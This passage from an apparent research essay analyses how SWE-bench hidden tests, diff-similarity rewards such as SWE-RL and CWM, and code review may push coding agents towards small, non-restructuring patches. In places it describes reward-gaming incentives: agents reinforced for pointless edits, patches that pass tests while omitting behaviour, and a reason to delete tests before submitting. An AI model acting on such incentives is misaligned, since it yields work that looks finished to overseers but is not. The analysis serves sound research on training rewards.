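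Code review is a stronger candidate explanation, because projects often merge a reference patch only after reviewers have asked for changes, while an agent on a benchmark submits its patch without review. *An Empirical Study on Refactoring-Inducing Pull Requests* (Coelho and Massoni, 2021) found that 30.2% of 1,845 merged pull requests in Apache's Java projects gained refactorings after their initial commits. In a sample of 228 pull requests that gained refactorings, review comments had prompted at least one refactoring in 58.3%.

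Together, the two figures imply that review leads to refactoring in roughly 18% of pull requests, close to the 15-point gap between agents and developers on Multi-SWE-bench. The match is partly luck, because the projects differ and some of those pull requests would have contained refactoring anyway. Even so, review could plausibly account for a large part of the gap. Agents' work also changes under review. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* lists refactoring among the frequent revisions before merging, at 27.1%, although some of it was minor, such as removing unused imports. A fairer comparison would use the developers' first drafts or have the agents' patches reviewed too.

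Developers also know things that the issue doesn't mention. A maintainer who expects to add a fourth file format next month has a good reason to write the shared function now, while an agent that sees only the repository and the issue lacks that reason. None of these studies measured how much this matters. To the extent that it does, the agent's small patch is a reasonable response to missing information, and the remedy is to tell the agent about the plans.

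Lack of skill could produce the same gap, and the poor record of method-level refactorings suggests that it contributed for the older models. But it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *From Cosmetic to Structural*, Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026) asked an agent to refactor and gave it reports from a code-analysis tool. Its edits shifted from cosmetic towards structural, so the same model could restructure more than it did without that guidance.

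## What does grading by hidden tests reward?

At least some agents can restructure code with guidance, so their tendency not to do it unprompted may depend on what earns a good score. Developers usually judge a coding agent by its resolve rate, the share of issues for which its patch passes all the hidden tests. Several developers also train agents on the same signal.

### From a pull request to a score

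To build SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues started with about 93,000 pull requests and kept the 11,407 merged ones that resolved an issue and changed test files. In each pull request, changes to files with a word like "test" in the path became the hidden tests, and all other changes became the reference patch.

Next, they ran the test files that the pull request had changed, first without the reference patch and then with it. Tests that failed and then passed were labeled fail-to-pass, and tests that passed both times were labeled pass-to-pass. They discarded any task that would not install or had no fail-to-pass test, which helped reduce the total to 2,294. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

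Grading repeats this procedure with the agent's patch in place of the developers'. If F is the set of fail-to-pass tests and P the set of pass-to-pass tests, the score of a patch p is:

score(p) = 1 if every test in F and P passes, and 0 otherwise

A test that fails to run counts as failed. There is no partial credit, so a patch that passes 51 of 52 tests scores the same as an empty one.

Patch size does not appear in this formula. In the library example, the guard and the shared function each score 1 if the tests pass, and so would a patch that added the guard and reformatted every file. Any pressure towards small patches must therefore be indirect. The chosen tasks may need only small changes, the tests may depend on names that a reorganisation would remove, and each extra edit may break something. Better structure earns no credit to offset those risks.

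### The tasks are mostly small

Published patch sizes are hard to compare because researchers count lines differently. In *SWE-Journey*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) recounted the reference patches of several task sets by one method, which counted added plus deleted lines outside the tests. They also had a language model label the kinds of work in each task, including architectural refactoring and clean-up of code structure.

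| Task set | Files per task | Lines per task | Tasks involving restructuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.25 | 14.3 | 2.0% |
| SWE-bench | 1.66 | 37.7 | – |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 1.74 | 47.8 | – |
| SWE-Gym | 2.48 | 69.8 | – |
| SWE-bench Pro | 5.07 | 169.5 | 13.7% |
| SWE-EVO | 21.15 | 610.3 | 20.8% |
| SWE-Journey | 10.23 | 768.3 | 30.0% |

SWE-EVO uses upgrades between versions of a project, and language models wrote the 30 long tasks in SWE-Journey. Many tasks in SWE-bench Verified are much smaller than its averages. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) reports that 161 of the 500 tasks in Verified need changes to only one or two lines. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 86% of the tasks in Verified change a single file, while its own refactoring tasks average 11.5 files.

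Newer benchmarks have much larger edits. Deng, Da and colleagues excluded edits of 10 lines or fewer from SWE-bench Pro, and report an average of 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, counted 146 lines for its Python tasks. *SWE-Touch* (2026) used 25 selected tasks from Pro that averaged 361 lines, and 25 from the DeepSWE benchmark that averaged 730.

SWE-bench's tasks are small partly because of how the benchmark was built. A pure refactoring does not change a program's behaviour, so it should not make a failing test pass unless the test calls a function that the refactoring created. But Jimenez and colleagues removed tasks whose tests raised import or missing-attribute errors before the fix, since an agent could hardly guess the new names. This filter probably also removed many bug fixes in which the developers reorganised code.

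The screening for Verified, which kept 500 of the 1,699 tasks reviewed, may have had a similar effect. Large changes are harder to describe fully in an issue, so selecting for well-described tasks would tend to favor small changes.

Training on such tasks could create a bias if a model learned that the answer is nearly always a small edit and people then used it on code that needed larger ones. This is less of a concern for Pro, which includes some purely structural work. When Ma and colleagues tried to write formal specifications for its 266 Python tasks, they could not specify 22 of them because the patches did not change behaviour in a way the specifications could express. Most of those patches only renamed or moved code.

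### When tests depend on names

A correct patch can fail a hidden test that calls a function the patch does not contain. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue was a request for pylint's diagram generator to read type hints. The developers' fix added a function, `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import by name even though the issue never mentions it. If an agent solves the problem without a function of that name, the test file fails to load and all its tests count as failed. The filter for import errors should have removed this task, but it remained in Verified.

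Whether this problem favours small patches depends on which names the tests use. In the library example, there are three possibilities:

| What the hidden tests call | Guard | Shared function |
|---|---|---|
| The library's public reading function | Passes | Passes |
| The first reader's own line-splitting routine | Passes | Fails if the agent deleted that routine |
| A new shared function that the issue does not name | Fails | Fails unless the agent guesses the name |

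Only tests that call the first reader's routine favour the guard over the shared function. Even then, the agent could keep the old routine as a one-line wrapper around the shared function, and both patches would pass. A careful developer might do the same to protect other code that calls the routine. The tests therefore penalise deleting and renaming more than patch size. In the pylint task, as in the last row of the table, a small patch and a large one fail for the same reason, so the task is poor evidence of pressure towards small patches.

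OpenAI found the pylint problem when it audited 138 tasks from Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and enforced details of one implementation. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked behaviour the description left out.

These percentages describe tasks that a strong model found difficult, so they shouldn't be applied to the whole benchmark. But even if every other task were sound, about 49 of the 500 would have narrow tests. The audit could also have missed tests that reject only reorganised solutions. If models nearly always keep the old routine, they would rarely fail such a test, and the task wouldn't look suspicious.

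OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the reference patch or details of the task description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one Django issue, a two-line early return much like the guard. When a model has memorized the reference patch, the size of its own patch is weak evidence of how large a patch it would otherwise write.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Where this matters, Pro lists the class and function names the tests use, so agents don't have to guess them. With this list, an agent can also reorganise other code with less risk of removing something the tests need.

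OpenAI later audited Pro as well, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. Investigator agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, with five assigned to each task, counted 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of Pro. By then, the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

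Some of the broken tasks had overly strict tests, while others had incomplete or misleading descriptions. Low test coverage, which lets an incomplete fix pass, is the flaw that most clearly favours the guard. It was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. OpenAI traces the strict tests to their origin in pull requests, where developers write tests to check one specific change, not to judge every possible solution.

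### The risk in each extra edit

A patch that changes more places has more chances to break something. Assume, purely for illustration, that each edited place has a 2% chance of making a hidden test fail, independently of the others. The risk for a patch that edits n places is then:

risk(n) = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

The risk of failing is 2% for one place, about 8% for four and about 33% for twenty. If the shared function counts as four places, one for each file, it passes about 92% of the time, while the guard passes 98% of the time.

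Even a small difference like this could influence training. Suppose a model chooses the guard with probability π and the shared function otherwise, and their pass rates are g and s. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the average push towards the guard is proportional to:

π(1 − π)(g − s)

With the assumed pass rates, g − s is about 0.06. The push is weak for a single task, but it could add up over thousands of similar ones. If both patches always passed, there would be no push, however different their sizes.

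The 33% figure is probably too high for most real patches, because errors in similar edits are seldom independent. If an agent replaces the same call in twenty places, one wrong assumption may break all of them. In the extreme case where all twenty edits succeed or fail together, the risk stays at 2%, the same as for a single edit.

Agents can also catch many breaks before they submit. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), a report on training an agent that shares its name with the later benchmark, describes how the agent learned to find and run a project's existing tests. If such checks caught nine in ten breaks, the risk would fall to 0.2% per place and about 4% for twenty places.

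Grading also misses some breaks because SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. If the library's developers changed only the first reader's test file, an agent could break the second reader for the library's users and still score 1.

On long tasks, leaving work unfinished seems to be a bigger problem than breaking existing behaviour. Deng, Wang and colleagues had 13 models build software for simulated users who revealed their requirements gradually. By the end, Claude Opus 5 passed 96% of the regression tests but only 52% of the tests for new functionality. When eleven of the models received all the requirements at once, they averaged 94% and 60%. Regressions still matter, because a single broken test would fail a task under SWE-bench's rule. But an agent that edited fewer places to avoid breaking tests would probably leave even more of the work undone.

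### Better structure earns nothing

The guard already earns the maximum score of 1, so the shared function cannot score higher, however much it improves the library. Even a tiny extra risk of failing the tests therefore makes the guard the better choice for an agent that is only trying to maximize its score. If the tests rewarded the improvement, for example by giving empty lines to all three readers, the guard would fail and the shared function might be worth the risk.

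Passing patches often leave out behaviour that the developers' patches include. Ma and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 on all 500 tasks in Verified, and its patches passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of them. Language-model auditors then looked for new tests that the developers' patch would pass and the agent's would fail. Only 58.2% of the tasks survived this audit, so nearly a third of the passing patches did not. (The paper gives this share as 26.8%, which is actually the drop in percentage points.)

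Like the stronger check by Goel and colleagues, this audit treats the developers' behaviour as correct, so some of the differences it finds may be harmless. It also measures missing behaviour, not poor structure. If the guard handled the reported case exactly as the developers' patch did, it might pass the audit even with all three copies of the routine still in place. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) makes the related point that two patches a benchmark accepts may not be equally maintainable.

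### Why patches may grow instead

A reward that ignores patch size also fails to discourage large patches. If an agent renames a few variables or adds some logging and the tests still pass, its score does not change, so the reward does not train it out of the habit. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers could shape test-based rewards to favour smaller patches, which implies that such rewards don't do so by themselves.

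Together AI describes how training could even encourage extra edits. An agent may find the right fix in its first ten steps and then patch "random files later on." If the tests still pass, the reward reinforces all of its actions, including the pointless edits. Together AI responded by excluding from training any session that ran out of time, steps or context. This removes some aimless sessions, but an agent that submits a bloated but passing patch within those limits still gets the full reward.

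Extra edits can also improve the chance of passing, because the agent cannot see what the hidden tests check. OpenAI's audit of Verified includes a task from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics. The original pull request fixed three problems in one function, but the task describes only one of them. Models often fixed that problem but failed the tests for the other two. An agent that handled more cases than the issue described might have passed. Together AI reports that its agent learned to think through edge cases during training, which may be a response to the same incentive, though the evidence is a few examples.

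This counterargument rules out the simple claim that grading by hidden tests generally favours short patches. Such grading seems instead to favour patches that add code over patches that reorganise it. A new condition or function seldom breaks existing tests, and it may make a hidden test pass. Deleting, renaming or merging code is more likely to break a test and earns no extra credit.

In the library, pasting the guard into all three readers may be the safest way to score well. The patch is longer and the duplication stays, but it keeps every existing name and would pass even if the hidden tests covered every reader. An agent that often made such choices would write larger patches than necessary while restructuring less than developers do. That matches the evidence so far on size and refactoring, although habits learned from human code could produce the same pattern.

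### How the score reaches a model

A benchmark can affect how agents behave only if developers train models on similar tasks or use the scores to decide which models, training methods or harnesses to keep.

Developers plausibly select models by their scores on Verified, which OpenAI notes became a standard metric in announcements of new models. But this selection does not seem to have favoured lean patches, since the models that solved more tasks in the comparison by Goel and colleagues did not write leaner patches than the rest. The comparison doesn't show whether selection has favoured models that avoid restructuring.

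Several developers say they train on tasks much like the benchmark's. Together AI trained its agent on about 4,500 tasks from R2E-Gym, leaving out projects that appear in Verified. The reward was 1 if the patch passed a selected sample of fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. After 200 training steps, the agent's resolve rate on Verified rose from 23% to 42%. NVIDIA's *SWE RL Case Study* (2026) describes a training environment "meant to be correlated with" Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual. The environment uses tasks from SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym, and also gives a reward of 1 when the final tests pass.

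*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports 24,667 tasks for training its code agent. Its developers searched millions of pairs of issues and pull requests, and kept a task only if the reference patch made at least one failing test pass and broke no passing tests. This rule, like the one for SWE-bench, excludes most pure refactorings. It could therefore limit how much restructuring a model practises, even though patch size is not part of the reward.

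Training tasks are not always as small as those in Verified. The reference patches in *SWE-rebench* (2025), a task set for both training and evaluation, average 142 lines in 3.5 files. But a few very large patches raise that average, and three-quarters of the tasks have reference patches of 112 lines or fewer.

The tasks a model learns from may also be smaller than the average task in its training set. Together AI's method compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that scored better than the others. If every attempt fails, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from the task. Together AI also tried SWE-Gym and another collection of tasks, but often no attempt succeeded. If agents fail large structural tasks most often, as seems likely, those tasks would contribute least to training until the agents improved.

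These disclosures come mainly from developers who publish their models' weights, and the strongest closed models may be trained differently. Among the published methods, the reward usually comes from tests. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends them as the main signal wherever a project's tests will run. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) also uses test results rather than similarity to the reference patch, arguing that this leaves fewer shortcuts for the model to exploit. It contrasts its method with SWE-RL, which rewards similarity to the reference patch and does not run the tests. In SWE-RL, the size and structure of the reference patch therefore directly affect the reward.

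## What do rewards computed from the diff teach?

A reward computed from the diff depends almost entirely on how the patch is written, which a test-based reward doesn't measure. The best-known example is SWE-RL, a training method that Meta researchers published in February 2025. It scores a patch by its similarity to the reference patch instead of running tests.

Rewards computed from the diff seem to be the most direct way for human habits to produce minimal-diff bias, since a model should learn to write guards if developers mostly do. The way the score is calculated supports part of that argument, but it can also favour a large patch over a small one.

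### How SWE-RL scores a patch

Each training example contains an issue, some of the project's code and the patch that the developers merged. Training on one example has four steps:

1. The model reads the issue and the full text of the relevant files. It has no tools and can't run anything.
2. It writes out its reasoning and then its edits. Each edit consists of a passage to find in a file and the text that should replace it.
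3. A program converts the edits into a diff. If the edits break the required format, the reward is −1. Otherwise the reward is the similarity between this diff and the reference patch, a number from 0 to 1 that Python's built-in SequenceMatcher calculates.
4. The model makes several attempts at the same issue, and the training algorithm, GRPO, reinforces those that scored above the group's average.

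The README for the released *SWE-RL* code, reproduced on the open-source software directory Ecosyste.ms, includes a toy example in which the reference patch adds type hints to the first line of a sorting function. A model that adds the same hints earns a reward of 1.

The trained model resolved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, about half of what leading models now achieve. That score depends on the pipeline around the model as well as the reward, because the pipeline chose the files to edit and used tests to rank the model's candidate patches.

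### What the similarity score favours

SequenceMatcher finds the longest unbroken stretch that two texts share, then repeats the search in the text before that stretch and in the text after it. If M is the number of matched elements and T is the total number of elements in both texts, the similarity is:

r = 2M / T

Identical patches score 1, and patches with nothing in common score 0. For plain text the elements are characters, but it is easier to follow the arithmetic with whole lines. Suppose the library's developers fixed the crash either with a 4-line guard or with a 40-line shared function, and the model might write either one:

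| Developers' patch | Model's patch | Matching lines | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-line guard | 4-line guard, slightly different | 3 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| 4-line guard | 40-line shared function | 3 | 6/44 = 0.14 |
| 40-line shared function | 4-line guard | 3 | 6/44 = 0.14 |
| 40-line shared function | 40-line shared function, written differently | 12 | 24/80 = 0.30 |

The guard scores far higher if the developers wrote the guard, but the model's shared function scores higher if they wrote the shared function, even though most of its lines differ from theirs. A patch that is much too short loses as much as one that is much too long, so the score doesn't favour small patches as such.

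The two advantages are unequal, though. The guard leads by 0.61 when it is the right guess, and the shared function leads by only 0.16. As with test-based rewards, the average push towards the guard is proportional to the difference between the two patches' average scores. If the developers wrote a guard for a fraction q of such issues, that difference is:

0.61q − 0.16(1 − q)

This is positive when q is above about 0.21. A model trained on these scores would therefore come to write guards more often, even if the developers had written a shared function for three out of four issues.

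This two-patch example assumes that the model can't tell from the issue which patch the developers chose. If it could, it would learn to write guards for some issues and shared functions for others. The example also assumes that the size of each advantage counts. GRPO in its original form also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which makes the pushes equally strong here. The break-even point then rises to one half, so the model would learn to write whichever patch the developers wrote more often.

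### When is another line worth adding?

The formula also determines which lines are worth including. Take a patch with M matches and T lines in total, and suppose the model could add one more line that has probability p of matching. The expected similarity would become 2(M + p)/(T + 1). This is higher than 2M/T when:

(M + p)T > M(T + 1), which simplifies to p > M/T = r/2

An extra line raises a patch's expected score only if the line's chance of matching is more than half the current score, assuming it doesn't disturb the existing matches. That chance must be above 37.5% for a patch that scores 0.75, but only above 7% for one that scores 0.14.

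Under this rule, an incomplete restructuring can score higher than a complete one. A deleted line is a copy of a line already in the file, so a model that knows which code has to go can reproduce it exactly. A new line matches only if the model picks the same names, arguments and layout as the developers. Suppose the 40-line reference consists of 10 deletions, which the model matches 90% of the time, and 30 new lines, which it matches 10% of the time. On average, the complete patch gets 12 matches and scores 0.30. A patch with only the deletions gets 9 matches but scores 0.36, because it and the reference total 50 lines instead of 80.

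The second patch removes the old routines without replacing them, so all three readers would stop working. It still scores higher, because each new line needed an 18% chance of matching to avoid lowering the score and had only 10%. Training probably wouldn't teach a model to write such patches, since GRPO can only reinforce patches that the model writes, and a model seldom writes one that only deletes code. But the reward also discourages any line that developers could have written in many ways, including lines that the project needs.

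The order of the code also affects the similarity. Suppose a model and the developers write the same shared function and the same other block of code, each 10 lines long, in one file but in opposite orders. SequenceMatcher matches text in order, so it can match only one of the two blocks. The similarity is 0.5, although the patches may behave identically.

Small patches can also be rewarded when they are wrong. The guard in the first row of the table differs from the developers' version in one line. That line might be a harmless rewording, or it might have the condition backwards, so that the reader discards every line with content and still crashes on the empty ones. The guard scores 0.75 by line count in either case, although any test would distinguish the two versions.

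The score therefore rewards the predictable part of the developers' patch. A guard leaves few choices open, so it will often be predictable, but some large changes are predictable too. If an issue specifies a new name for a function, a patch that renames it in 20 files could score close to 1. The score disadvantages work that requires design decisions, such as where to put a shared function and what parameters to give it.

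### Exact matches and cut-offs

SWE-RL also tested a stricter reward that gave credit only for an exact match with the reference patch. The graded reward led to better repairs, probably because exact matches are too rare to give GRPO much to learn from.

An exact-match reward would also favour short references much more strongly than a graded one would. If a model has a 90% chance of matching each line, independently of the others, it reproduces a 4-line patch exactly 66% of the time and a 40-line patch 1.5% of the time, but its graded score averages 0.9 on both. Partial credit therefore removes most of the disadvantage that comes from length alone, though patches that are harder to predict still score lower.

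A cut-off brings some of the disadvantage back. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared several rewards of this kind while training NVIDIA's small open models. Their main reward replaced text matching with a judgement of meaning. They asked a second model, Kimi-Dev-72B, whether the two patches were semantically similar, and used the probability it gave to "yes" as the reward. An exact textual match earned 1, an edit that left the code unchanged earned 0, and a patch that couldn't be parsed earned −1.

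The researchers trained one 14-billion-parameter model with text similarity and with judged similarity, each with and without a rule that set scores below 0.5 to 0. They then measured the resolve rate, averaged over four runs, both when the prompt contained the files that needed editing and when it contained the four likeliest files according to the system's own search:

| Reward | Right files supplied | Files found by search |
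|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 41.7% | 38.8% |
| Text similarity | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| Text similarity with cut-off | 42.8% | 41.6% |
| Judged similarity | 43.0% | 42.3% |
| Judged similarity with cut-off | 42.9% | 42.1% |

Judged similarity did slightly better than text similarity. The cut-off improved the results for text similarity on all four measures, which also included the share of tasks solved at least once in four attempts, but by only 0.2 to 1.2 points. It made the results for judged similarity slightly worse on three of the four. Wang and colleagues conclude that a low text score is mostly noise, while a low judged score still carries information. That is plausible, but one point on SWE-bench Verified is five tasks, so chance could explain most of these differences.

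The cut-off matters more for minimal-diff bias than these small gains suggest. A patch as long as the reference now has to match at least half of its lines to earn anything. In the library example, the model's guard meets that threshold only when the developers also wrote a guard, and its shared function never does. When the developers wrote the shared function, both of the model's patches earn 0, so the push towards restructuring disappears. When they wrote a guard, the push towards the guard grows from 0.61 to 0.75. The reward therefore favours the guard on average, no matter how rarely the developers wrote one.

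This is an inference from the formula, because the comparison reports resolve rates but doesn't describe the patches. The choice of training tasks may also have weakened the effect. Wang and colleagues filtered out the most predictable fixes by keeping only issues for which fewer than four of eight sampled answers had a similarity above 0.5.

Using a model to compare the meaning of patches instead of their text could reduce the penalty on restructuring, because the model can match a shared function to the developers' version even if the names differ. The reward still depends on which fix the developers chose. If they wrote the guard, the model might rate the shared function as similar because it stops the same crash, or as different because it does much more. The rating depends on what the model counts as "similar", and the model doesn't run either patch.

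After training with the judged reward, the final 14-billion-parameter model resolved 43.1% of SWE-bench Verified. Together AI's agent, which has more than twice as many parameters and learned from tests, resolved 42.2%. The systems differ in too many ways to show which reward is better, but a model can evidently become competitive at passing tests even if this stage of its training uses none.

The same system favors small patches much more explicitly when it chooses what to submit. In one set-up, it generates up to 32 candidate patches per issue and ranks them by how many tests they pass. It breaks ties by majority vote, then by choosing the shortest solution. If the guard and the shared function passed the same tests and received equally many votes, the guard would win because it is shorter. This rule affects which patch the system submits but not what the model learns.

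### Mixing tests with similarity

Meta later combined the two kinds of reward. *CWM* (2025) describes the Code World Model, an open model that learned to resolve issues as an agent, with a command line, editing tools and up to 128 turns per task. The reward is 1 if its patch passes all the hidden tests. If the patch fails any of them, the reward is 0 when its SWE-RL similarity score is above 0.5 and −1 otherwise.

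The developers say they added similarity to the reward to encourage the model to find the right place in the code and produce something closer to the reference patch, and to provide a signal on issues that the model never solves. They used two fixed values instead of a sliding scale because they expected that rewarding patches with low similarity would make training less stable. They report that the design helped in an early experiment.

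For the library, using the similarities calculated above, the rewards would be:

| Model's patch | Passes the tests | Fails, developers wrote the guard | Fails, developers wrote the shared function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Shared function, written differently | 1 | −1 | −1 |

A shared function that passes the tests loses no reward for differing from the developers' patch. This is a large improvement on SWE-RL, whose reward would give the same function 0.14 or 0.30. Similarity affects the reward only when a patch fails, but among those patches it has the same lopsided effect as the cut-off. A failed guard can earn more than a failed shared function when the developers wrote a guard, but the two earn the same when the developers wrote a shared function.

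The effect may not be minor. A failing patch that looks right earns 1 point more than one that looks wrong, and a working patch earns only 1 point more than that. GRPO's division by the standard deviation could have changed the weight of these differences, but the developers dropped it, partly because it distorts the influence of easy and hard tasks.

The similarity score matters more often when the model fails more often. Before this training, the model had failed every attempt on 5,700 of the 12,600 tasks in the final set, with at least 32 attempts per task. On those tasks, similarity would have supplied nearly all of the signal. The developers reduced its influence by sampling the hard tasks less often at first and by adding the hidden test to the prompts for those tasks, which raised the success rate from 0 to about 30%. They removed the tests from the prompts later in training.

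If agents fail most often on large structural tasks, similarity will have the most influence where its effect on restructuring is worst. A model that can't yet write a working shared function would earn −1 on nearly every attempt at these tasks, whether or not it tried to restructure, so it would learn little about restructuring from them. Meanwhile, it would keep earning rewards for near misses on issues with short references.

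The reward can also penalize thorough testing. In *CWM*, the agent is prompted to check its work by writing comprehensive tests. If the agent leaves a 36-line test in a patch with the 4-line guard, and the comparison includes test files, the similarity falls from 0.75 to 0.14. A failed attempt would then receive −1 instead of 0, so the agent would have a reason to delete its tests before submitting.

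### How common are these rewards?

Few published methods for training agents to resolve issues now use text similarity as the main reward. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, which covers more than 50 papers up to December 2025, presents SWE-RL as the system that replaced tests with similarity, and describes similarity elsewhere in issue resolution as an auxiliary signal. Similarity rewards are more common when the model's output can't be run. For example, a code-completion model often produces a fragment of a program, so its developers may have to compare the fragment with what a programmer wrote.

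The main argument for avoiding tests was the resources needed to run them. Each attempt needs its own copy of the project in a container, and Wang and colleagues note that this had limited earlier training sets to around 10,000 tasks. That obstacle seems to have shrunk. In a later case study that rewards patches for passing tests, NVIDIA estimates that an attempt needs about one CPU core. A typical training step in its preliminary experiments runs 32 attempts at each of 16 tasks, or 512 at once. This takes substantial computing, but a company that trains large models can easily provide it.

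Newer methods give partial credit based on test results, which weakens the case for using similarity to the developers' patch to learn from failures. The reward in *Socratic-SWE* (2026) adds three terms: a bonus if every test passes, the share of failing tests that the patch fixed, and the share of passing tests that it left intact. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) scores a repository edit as the share of target tests gained minus the share of protected tests broken, with a bonus for a complete solution.

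This kind of partial credit doesn't help on many SWE-bench tasks, because the median task has only one fail-to-pass test. On such a task, an agent that found the right function but made a small mistake would get no more credit for the fix than one that edited the wrong file. A similarity score can distinguish these two failures, which may be why similarity remains attractive as a supplement.

Other researchers have replaced both tests and text comparison with a model's judgement. *SWE-RM* (2025) argues for scoring an agent's whole attempt without running the code, partly because good tests are scarce and partly to reduce "bias toward specific patches." *Scalable Supervising Software Agents with Patch Reasoner* (2025) trains a model to compare several patches for the same issue and decide which are correct. The model judged 72.2% of patches for SWE-bench Verified correctly, and the researchers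 trained a small agent on its verdicts alone. Such a model does not compare patches with a reference patch, but it may have learned to favour small changes. *BoostAPR* (2026) favours them directly by subtracting a penalty for the size of the edit from its reward.

Judging by the published evidence, rewards based on text similarity are too rare to be a main source of minimal-diff bias in current agents, though they could still matter for particular models, such as the Code World Model.

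The reference patch can influence training even when nobody measures similarity to it. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), tests set the basic reward, and the model being trained then adjusts the scores by comparing its own attempts. It compares only attempts with the same test result, and the adjustments are small enough that a passing attempt always outranks a failing one. The researchers give the model the developers' patch as context for judging the agent's behaviour during these comparisons, but they don't compute a similarity score.

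A judge given the developers' guard might still score the attempt that resembles it higher. The shared function could then lose to the guard even though both pass the tests, whereas the reward in *CWM* treats passing patches as equal. If the developers had written the shared function instead, the judge might identify what the guard left out.

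## What do code reviewers accept, and how does that reach the model?

Maintainers merged nearly all the reference patches behind these benchmarks and rewards, so reviewers' preferences could shape a model's habits even if no reviewer saw its work. Reviewers like small changes, and the usual argument is that models learn to make them for this reason, but reviewers seem to object more to clutter than to size. Developers have documented few of the routes by which these preferences could reach a model.

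### Small changes and separate changes

Small changes are usually quicker to read and easier to undo. They also conflict less often with other people's work. In *AgenticFlict* (2026), a dataset of merge conflicts in agents' pull requests, larger pull requests were more prone to conflicts. But size is only a rough guide to review effort. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* notes that a long, explicit implementation may be easier to understand than a short, complex one.

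*Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi, 2022) collects projects' written advice on the size of code changes, along with earlier measurements. Google advises that 100 lines is a reasonable size and 1,000 lines is too large, and the Linux project asks contributors to "separate each logical change into a separate patch". Actual changes are often well under 100 lines. Sadowski and colleagues reported a median of 24 lines at Google in 2018. In 2013, Rigby and Bird found medians of 25 lines for Apache and 78 for Chrome, but 263 for the telecommunications company Lucent.

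In a 2008 study of two open-source projects, the audio format FLAC and the file system OpenAFS, Weissgerber and colleagues found that small patches (up to 15 lines in FLAC and 24 in OpenAFS) were more likely than average to be accepted. But other researchers who examined rejected patches in Eclipse and Mozilla could attribute only 0.3% of the rejections to excessive size. Both findings can be true if reviewers dislike something that large patches tend to contain. Luo and colleagues, citing earlier research, suggest that the problem is unnecessary or mixed changes.

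Kudrjavets and colleagues' main finding is that a pull request's size had no relation to how long it took to merge, across 845,316 pull requests from 100 popular GitHub projects. They found the same in 401,790 reviews on two other platforms. This also counts against the idea that reviewers simply dislike large changes, but it concerns speed, not acceptance, and they allow that splitting a pull request may still improve its chances of acceptance.

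In the library example, the patch that adds the shared function changes 40 lines for one purpose, which is well within Google's limit. A reviewer would have more reason to complain if the patch also renamed variables in an unrelated module. Google's guidance asks contributors to send most refactoring separately from bug fixes and features, though it allows small clean-ups alongside other work. A contributor who followed it would open one pull request to replace the three copies with a shared function, and another to make that function handle empty lines. An agent that sends only the guard hasn't followed this advice, because it has left out the refactoring.

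Reviewers also ask for better structure. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites a study by Haider and Zimmermann in which refactoring was the second most common theme in review comments on agents' pull requests, after functional correctness. Of the 92,042 such comments that Farrag studied, 6.5% named an existing function, file or other item outside the change. In one, the reviewer suggested an existing function that people used more often. The true share is probably higher, because Farrag's matching software missed many references.

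If the library already had a shared line-splitting function, a reviewer could also point that out and ask the agent to use it instead of the guard. But reviewers may not always do so. Another study that Farrag cites, of a single Python project, found that agents often failed to reuse code when they could have, yet reviewers responded more neutrally or positively to agents' contributions than to people's.

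### Would maintainers merge patches that pass the tests?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review patches for a study published in March 2026. They decided whether they would merge each patch, without knowing whether an agent or a person had written it. The study covered 296 patches by five models from mid-2024 to late 2025. Of these, 265 had passed the hidden tests, and METR included the other 31 to check whether the tests rejected good work.

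The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the agents' merge rates by 68%, so a model with a 34% merge rate scores 50%. On this adjusted scale, the agents scored about 24 points lower on average than on the hidden tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for noise in their decisions.

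Maintainers chose a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't fix the issue properly, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, though some rejections had no documented reason. No category was specific to missing structural work. A maintainer who wanted the shared function might have chosen "code quality", which covers departures from a project's standards, but that category also covers verbose code, which is almost the opposite complaint.

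METR's study was unlikely to detect a demand for restructuring. The human patches averaged about 17 lines, and if the 2% figure for restructuring tasks in Verified applies here, only about two of the 95 tasks involved any. METR also removed leftover debugging files and told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which removed two common reasons for complaint. The agents couldn't revise their patches after feedback, whereas the human patches had already been through review. The study is good evidence that passing tests isn't enough for a merge, but it doesn't show whether maintainers wanted larger or smaller patches.

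### Which agent pull requests do maintainers merge?

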